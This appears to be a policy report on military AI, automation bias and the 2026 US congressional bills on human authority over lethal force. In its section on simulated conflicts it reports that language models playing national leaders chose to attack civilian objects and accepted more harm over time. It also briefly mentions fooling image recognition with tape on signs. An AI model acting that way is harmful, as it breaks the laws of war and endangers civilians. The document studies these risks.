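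Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University thinks a technical fix would leave much of the problem unsolved. In Erskine's report, she argues that making software transparent should not take priority over social and political transparency, or come at its expense. A defence ministry could publish a full explanation of how its model works while refusing to say what it hopes to achieve by a war. Baggiarini also worries that military AI is spreading while democracy declines and authoritarian politics grows, and she wants more effort to keep authoritarian ideals out of decisions about using force. She warns about a trend but does not show that AI has already made any particular war less legitimate.

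Logan's proposal deals with blame after an unjust or illegal war. Bureaucracies normally leave minutes and memos that investigators can use to hold officials to account. If software replaces some of the discussions these documents record, the paper trail may disappear. Logan suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators could apportion responsibility without complete records or certainty about how a model worked.

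This would come too late for a parliament debating whether to begin a war. Members could ask the minister to make the case from the underlying evidence, such as troop movements or intercepted orders, without citing the software's score. If the minister couldn't, members would have good reason to vote no. Where leaders can use force without a vote, as British and American leaders often do, a minister could apply the same test in private before signing the order.

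### What the experiments show

#### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the closest test of automation bias in a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft they saw in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

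In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because the AI was wrong in only about half of those trials. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

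The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. Each cadet faced five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper analyses 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, and to count the cadet's unchanged answer as a rejection.

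The cadets' response to confidence in the adviser is more relevant to leaders. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it also gives whoever writes the description influence over the decision.

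A president deciding on war has nothing like the guide to wing shapes to check the answer against, but may have weeks rather than seconds, and a staff who can object. The public's results date from before or around the release of ChatGPT, so some of the difference may reflect the military participants' three more years of experience with AI rather than their military training. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. People might therefore fail to check a rare false warning from a system that had given good daily intelligence summaries for years.

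#### War college officers

Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed people closer to real decisions on war. He asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts, about their trust in AI during a crisis. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to estimate the effect of each.

According to Lushenko's summary in Erskine's report, the officers generally trusted AI. They trusted it more when it was precise, when its purpose was not lethal and when people oversaw it. They also cared about whether it protected civilians and soldiers, helped the mission and was supervised by regulators, particularly international ones.

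These officers' attitudes matter because they may one day decide which AI findings reach a minister. But the survey only asked them about hypothetical systems. An officer who favours human oversight in a questionnaire might still approve a recommendation in the middle of the night without reading it. Lushenko's results are better evidence of what would persuade the armed forces to adopt a system than of how carefully they would use it.

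#### The public in nine countries

Voters may not be much of a check on AI advice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The lowest-rated use in every country was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

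People were more willing to accept AI that analyses satellite images, identifies potential targets or suggests attacks for a person to consider. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. A one-point increase in that belief was associated with a 0.45-point increase in support for military AI, compared with 0.17 points for the same increase in hawkishness. Moral opposition to autonomous killing predicted lower support for autonomous lethal weapons, but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined.

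None of the questions covered AI advice on starting a war, which people might judge more harshly than advice during a battle. The results still suggest that a leader could meet the public's main objection by promising never to let a machine fire on its own. That leader could then adopt a system that recommended going to war, perhaps with few voters noticing.

#### Language models in simulated conflicts

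Drinkall had the language models GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 play national leaders in 90 simulated conflicts, which were set in three regions and lasted several turns each. The models were the standard releases, with no military training.

All three models chose to attack civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a conflict went on, and Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

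The study measured whom the models attacked once a conflict was under way, so it does not show whether they would advise starting a war. It also included no human leader who could refuse a bad suggestion. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, and a defence ministry would probably adapt a model before using it. The difference between models should still worry ministers. LLaMA-3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5, so an official who picked a supplier on price could unknowingly change the advice a leader gets in a crisis.

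#### A better test

An experiment on decisions to go to war would need participants who had made such decisions or advised on them. Researchers could recruit former ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs for a simulated crisis and give randomly chosen teams an AI briefing with a serious error. Other teams would get the same briefing from a human analyst. The researchers could then record who asked for the underlying evidence, who found the error and how many teams went to war. They would learn more about leaders from even twenty such teams than from another thousand judgements about aircraft.

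### Could AI strengthen civilian control?

Critics of AI advice should compare it with the advice leaders get now, which is often poor. Renic, who is sceptical of AI, accepts that governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. In 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks software could narrow and rank commanders' options, help them picture a complicated situation, and offset fatigue and emotion. But narrowing the options would be useful only if the leader could see what the software had left out.

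Civilians might gain more than commanders, because their own AI systems could reduce the information advantage that Feaver attributes to officers. A defence minister with an independent AI system could ask why the generals had offered no option short of an air campaign, which of their assumptions mattered most, and what would have to be true for sanctions to work. This would make the unequal dialogue that Cohen recommends easier, especially for a minister with no military background.

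The minister's system would need its own data, and staff who did not answer to the generals. Otherwise the minister would hear the armed forces' view twice and mistake the repetition for confirmation. It would also need a trustworthy supplier. Miah Hammond-Errey, another contributor to the project, argues that AI concentrates power in the few companies that control the data, computing and networks behind it. A minister can dismiss a general who gives bad advice, but replacing a company that runs much of the government's software could take years.

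Erskine and Miller worry that rival agencies will each build their own systems and leave a leader with conflicting assessments in a crisis. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which cooperate badly. Some conflict is useful for civilian control, though, because it shows the leader that the matter is uncertain and that someone has to make a judgement, which a single agreed assessment can hide.

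Checks take time, and an adversary might exploit the delay. Osonde Osoba, who proposes a minimum standard of governance for military AI, admits that inefficient checks could slow a state's response enough to weaken deterrence. This danger is serious when missiles are in the air, but small in a war like that of 2026, in which the attackers chose the date and had months to question their advice.

Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham and Marcus Holmes of the College of William & Mary suggest that AI could also help leaders understand an adversary's fears. They use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for a leader's openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions helped cause that fear. Software might find signs of fear that analysts had missed in historical and current data. Wheeler and Holmes explore the idea through thought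 experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders.

Thought experiments cannot show that this would work in a new crisis. A model asked about the Cuban missile crisis was probably trained on histories that explain what the Soviet leaders were thinking. In a live crisis it would have only what the adversary said and did, some of it meant to deceive. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

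Even so, a leader could use software this way without believing everything it produced. The leader could set it to give the strongest case that the adversary is afraid and the strongest case that the adversary is preparing to attack. In the invented crisis over the missile sites, the case for fear might be that the adversary built them because it expected to be bombed. The leader could then ask why nobody had put talks on the list.

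## The 2026 bills in Congress on human authority over lethal force

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress who had struggled to find out how the armed forces used AI in Iran wrote bills to regulate the military's use of AI. The bills would keep a person in charge of lethal force, but they contain much less about whether that person should be a civilian.

### The rule in force

The Pentagon has had its own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

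The directive relies on reviews and tests instead of bans. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary, a civilian, can waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

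Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants firmer rules in law. In a June letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) and two allied groups pointed out that the directive's key phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

Two days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. In it, Trump criticised America's rivals for their lack of human oversight and asked for AI that respects the chain of command, but did not mention human judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

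Senator Ruben Gallego had warned Hegseth in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a badly tested weapon to cause such an accident, so that an ally would close its bases to American forces.

The directive's definitions are also disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a new command to use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were already working to a timetable, two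 months after Hegseth proposed the command.

### The Senate's HALO Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to find, rank, recommend or attack targets.

The bill would require the defence secretary to ensure that a "designated commander" is responsible for the result of each attack, or each "class of engagements", however much the AI contributed. That commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Because one commander could be responsible for a whole class of attacks, the bill would permit pre-delegation. For example, a commander could approve attacks on any missile launcher in a certain valley and leave the weapon to find the launchers.

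The weapon would have to complete its attacks within a set time and area, and against a set group of targets. If it could not, it would have to stop until people had assessed the problem. But the bill sets no maximum for any of these limits, so a commander could allow attacks across a whole country for six months.

The weapon could not attack targets that nobody had authorised, or materially enlarge the target set or the area, unless the designated commander first conducted an independent review. The same clause requires a review before the weapon takes "actions contravening applicable law", which suggests that a commander could approve them. This is probably a drafting error, because a later section forbids unlawful uses of AI, but Congress should fix it.

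Each system would also keep records of its target data, its decision logic and what the operators and the commander did, in enough detail for a later review. The inquiry into the USS Vincennes had no such record of what the captain and his senior advisers did.

Under the bill, an unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets that a person had already selected. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, by contrast, gave commanders more authority when communications failed. However, the bill lets operators select "general classes" of targets beforehand. If an operator had selected every tank of a certain model, a drone that had lost contact might still be allowed to search for and attack them.

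Most of the bill does not apply to cyber weapons, or to systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. Software that only listed buildings for officers to consider would therefore be exempt from the rules on records and accountable commanders. A misidentified building on a target list led to the strike on the school at Minab.

### An accountable officer

The HALO Act defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. The president and the defence secretary are civilians, so neither could hold that role. In the Iran war, the designated commander would probably have been Admiral Cooper.

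With more than 1,000 targets on the first day, Cooper could not have exercised "ultimate discretion" over each one. He would have had to approve classes of attack and leave individual targets to officers below him, much as he presumably did. The bill would make clear who was responsible for a bad strike, but the same people would still decide on it.

Giving an officer "ultimate" control over force is also odd in a country whose constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Schiff presumably meant that the officer, not the machine, should have the last word. The bill neither stops presidents from making decisions about force themselves nor requires them to make any. By contrast, Germany's rule on deploying troops in a disaster that affects several states requires the cabinet to decide.

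Both parties share this focus on machines. In May, Vice-President J.D. Vance told air force cadets that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". A decision by either a lieutenant or a president would meet that standard.

Civilians would have a larger role before the weapon is built. The under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering would have to verify its design jointly with the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development began. A second review would take place before the forces received the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers would check, among other things, that a commander could really control the weapon and that its limits on time, area and targets worked. All three must agree, so either civilian could block the weapon.

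The directive already requires a similar review. The bill would make the review a legal requirement, and its review section has no waiver for urgent needs. It would also require a new review if the algorithms, intended targets or expected surroundings changed materially. This matters for AI because a software update can change how a weapon behaves without changing how it looks.

Congress would get reports twice a year, including accounts of incidents in which civilians died. About a year after the bill became law, the defence secretary would have to attest which existing systems complied and "immediately cease all use" of the rest. But the bill also provides for him to submit any justification for continuing to use them, and a secretary who wanted to keep a weapon in service would probably rely on that provision.

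### The House bill and the non-AI check

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in a text dated 15 July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because oversight by a human on the loop might be enough.

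The bill's most useful provision would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The rule would last for five years after the bill became law and would not apply to missile defence.

The check helps most when the other source is independent and recent. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. If analysts compare each target with new photographs and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, five wrong targets remain. If they compare it with the same old database that caused the software's mistakes, all 20 could pass. A database entry typed by a person ten years ago is a non-AI source, so a commander could comply with the rule and still bomb a building that had since become a school. The House could fix this by requiring evidence that the software had not used and setting a maximum age for it.

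The time limit has a similar weakness, because the check would end after five years even if software had not improved enough to make it unnecessary. It would be safer to end the check only after the Pentagon had published error rates for checked and unchecked targets.

### Five seconds to decide

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a pause of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells and similar munitions would be exempt. In a longer paper, ARI adds that commanders could waive the pause if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress.

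The figure comes mostly from research on drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and that picture kept improving until about seven seconds. ARI takes its upper bound from research on telling friends from enemies in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification worse. This research is a poor guide to how long a person should think, because it tested the effect of outdated information. Ten seconds of thought with current information may be a benefit.

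Past cases suggest that five seconds is too short to change much:

- ARI says that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, while other accounts give the crew about a minute. A five-second rule might have changed nothing on either figure.
- The West Point cadets had longer than five seconds for each aircraft and still sometimes followed the AI's wrong advice.
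- The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names took four times the proposed minimum.
- One officer could approve 1,000 targets at five seconds each in 83 minutes.

ARI accepts that the pause guarantees nothing without training, good displays and commanders who expect people to question the machine. Its better argument is that requiring the pause would shift the burden of proof to commanders. Human approval would become the default, and a commander who wanted a weapon to attack without it would need an exemption or a waiver. Congress would then learn how often commanders used waivers, and that information would be useful even if the pause itself achieved little.

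The HALO Act includes a more promising but optional approach. It says that tests of a weapon "may" examine whether operators have enough time to use their judgment and can reject a recommendation. If Congress made that test compulsory, engineers could plant wrong targets among the right ones and measure how long operators needed to notice them. Operators would surely need longer for a building than for a drone.

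### What reached the annual defence bill

The annual defence policy bill was the most likely way for any of these rules to become law, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The language also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

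The committee kept the directive's phrase about human judgment and tried to specify what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record how it selected its targets. HALO has one designated commander, whereas the committee refers to "commanders and operators" who exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee would also put the existing review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. At the same time, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

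The committee was stricter on nuclear weapons and would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate one. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. A president could therefore decide to launch missiles at targets that software had chosen.

Enforcement would depend on offices with few resources. The committee gave much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the department wanted to cut by two-thirds. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a congressional audit showing that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

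The House did less at first, and ARI complained that the House draft did not match the scale of the change in warfare. Representative Ilhan Omar proposed a modest addition, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required an existing report to Congress to assess how the Pentagon ensures "human command responsibility" for autonomous weapons. Cooper and Burke report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's version.

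The procurement and research titles of a later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. They contain no general rule on human judgment. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they appear in another part of the final act.

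### Three objections

#### Delay costs lives

A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 1,250 metres in five seconds, so even a short pause before firing can kill people. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 shots, of which 20 are at the wrong target. If a quick check catches one mistake in ten, it spares two innocent targets. If the pause also lets 0.5 per cent of the 980 real attackers through, about five reach their targets. The pause could easily do more harm than good for a ship under attack. Delaying a strike on a warehouse lets no attackers through, so officers could take five hours to check the target and catch far more than one mistake in ten.

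The proposals mostly allow for this by exempting missile defence, but the exemptions differ in scope. The HALO Act exempts defensive systems only if there is too little time to authorise each shot and nobody's death or serious injury is a foreseeable result. The Vincennes's shot at a supposed F-14 would not have qualified, because a fighter has a crew. This distinction is sensible, but the exemption needs rewording because, read literally, it covers "unmanned aircraft systems" themselves, when Schiff probably meant defences against them.

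#### Approval becomes a formality

A law can require approval without ensuring that anyone thinks before giving it. ARI describes how, after the Tornado shootdown, the army put its Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system had a target and fired automatically, mistakenly killing an American F/A-18 pilot. The director either did not know or did not remember that the order would have this effect.

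This objection is a good reason to test whether approval works rather than abolish it. HALO's records would help if investigators used them to measure how often operators rejected a recommendation and how long they took. They would help more if Congress also saw the figures.

#### Adversaries will not wait

ARI concedes that if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second minimum would put American forces at a disadvantage. The problem is worst where an enemy jams communications. A drone that needs permission for each target is useless once it loses its link. Under HALO it could still attack targets that a person had already selected, but an enemy could jam the link and then move its launchers.

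Speed does not help much if the weapon attacks the wrong target, and a rival can exploit haste as well as delay. ARI notes that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign have made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy who knows that a weapon fires without human approval has a strong reason to look for similar tricks. The objection about speed also has little bearing on planned strikes. An American officer reviewing the file on a weapons depot does not need to match the millisecond reaction time of a Chinese weapon.

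### Setting limits before the operation

Political leaders could instead approve an operation's purpose and limits beforehand, and let officers or machines act quickly within them. A defence secretary might allow drones to hunt missile launchers in one stretch of desert for six hours. The order could limit the drones to eight attacks, forbid attacks within two kilometres of a village, and require the drones to return if they lost contact. The secretary could read and question such an order in an hour, before the fighting began.

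Limits of this kind work best against mistakes that people can foresee. If most errors happen near villages, keeping the drones away from villages prevents those errors without anyone having to spot each one. A cap on the number of attacks also limits the damage if the software is badly wrong. Having a person approve each shot works better against mistakes nobody foresaw, such as targeting a launcher that turns out to be a film prop, if that person has time to look.

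Schiff's bill requires limits but leaves their size to the armed forces, so they could be too wide to mean anything. Hegseth's "maxed out" authorities in the Iran war were also set in advance. Congress could make the bill a measure for civilian control with a fairly small change, by requiring the defence secretary to sign the outer limits for each class of attack. The limits would have an expiry date, and the armed services committees would get a classified copy. Presidents did something similar when they agreed limits on expected civilian deaths with Central Command.

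### Two attacks under each proposal

In the first of two invented cases, a ship's radar detects an uncrewed missile 5 km away, flying at 600 metres per second over empty sea. The ship's automatic gun must open fire before the missile comes within 2 km, which leaves five seconds. In the second, software proposes bombing a building in three days' time because a six-year-old record lists it as a weapons store, but families now live there.

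| Proposal | Ship's gun | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The crew may supervise the gun in automatic mode | An officer uses "appropriate" judgment |
| HALO Act | Exempt | A senior officer answers for the strike and the system keeps records, unless the software only identifies possible targets |
| House bill | Exempt | A person oversees or approves the strike, and the commander checks the target with a non-AI source |
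| Five-second minimum | Exempt | The officer has at least five seconds |
| Senate committee's rules | The crew can supervise and stop the gun | Officers can intervene, and the system records why it chose the building |
| Limits set in advance | Automatic fire only in this patch of sea, today, at fast objects below 100 metres | No strike on evidence more than 90 days old |

The proposals hardly differ for the gun. ARI exempts such systems because a five-second pause would use up all the time available. The limits set in advance add some protection, because an airliner would not be flying below 100 metres over open sea.

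The differences are much larger in the case of the building. The five-second minimum would do almost nothing for the families. HALO's records would help investigators after the families were dead. The House bill would probably save them if the commander used new drone footage, but not if he used the old record. The 90-day limit would stop the strike until someone checked again, but it wouldn't protect the families if the record were a month old and they had moved in last week. A commander who had to meet both conditions would be much less likely to kill them.

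The defence secretary could not take part in the decision to fire the gun. He would have three days to look at the building, but none of the bills would require him to do so.
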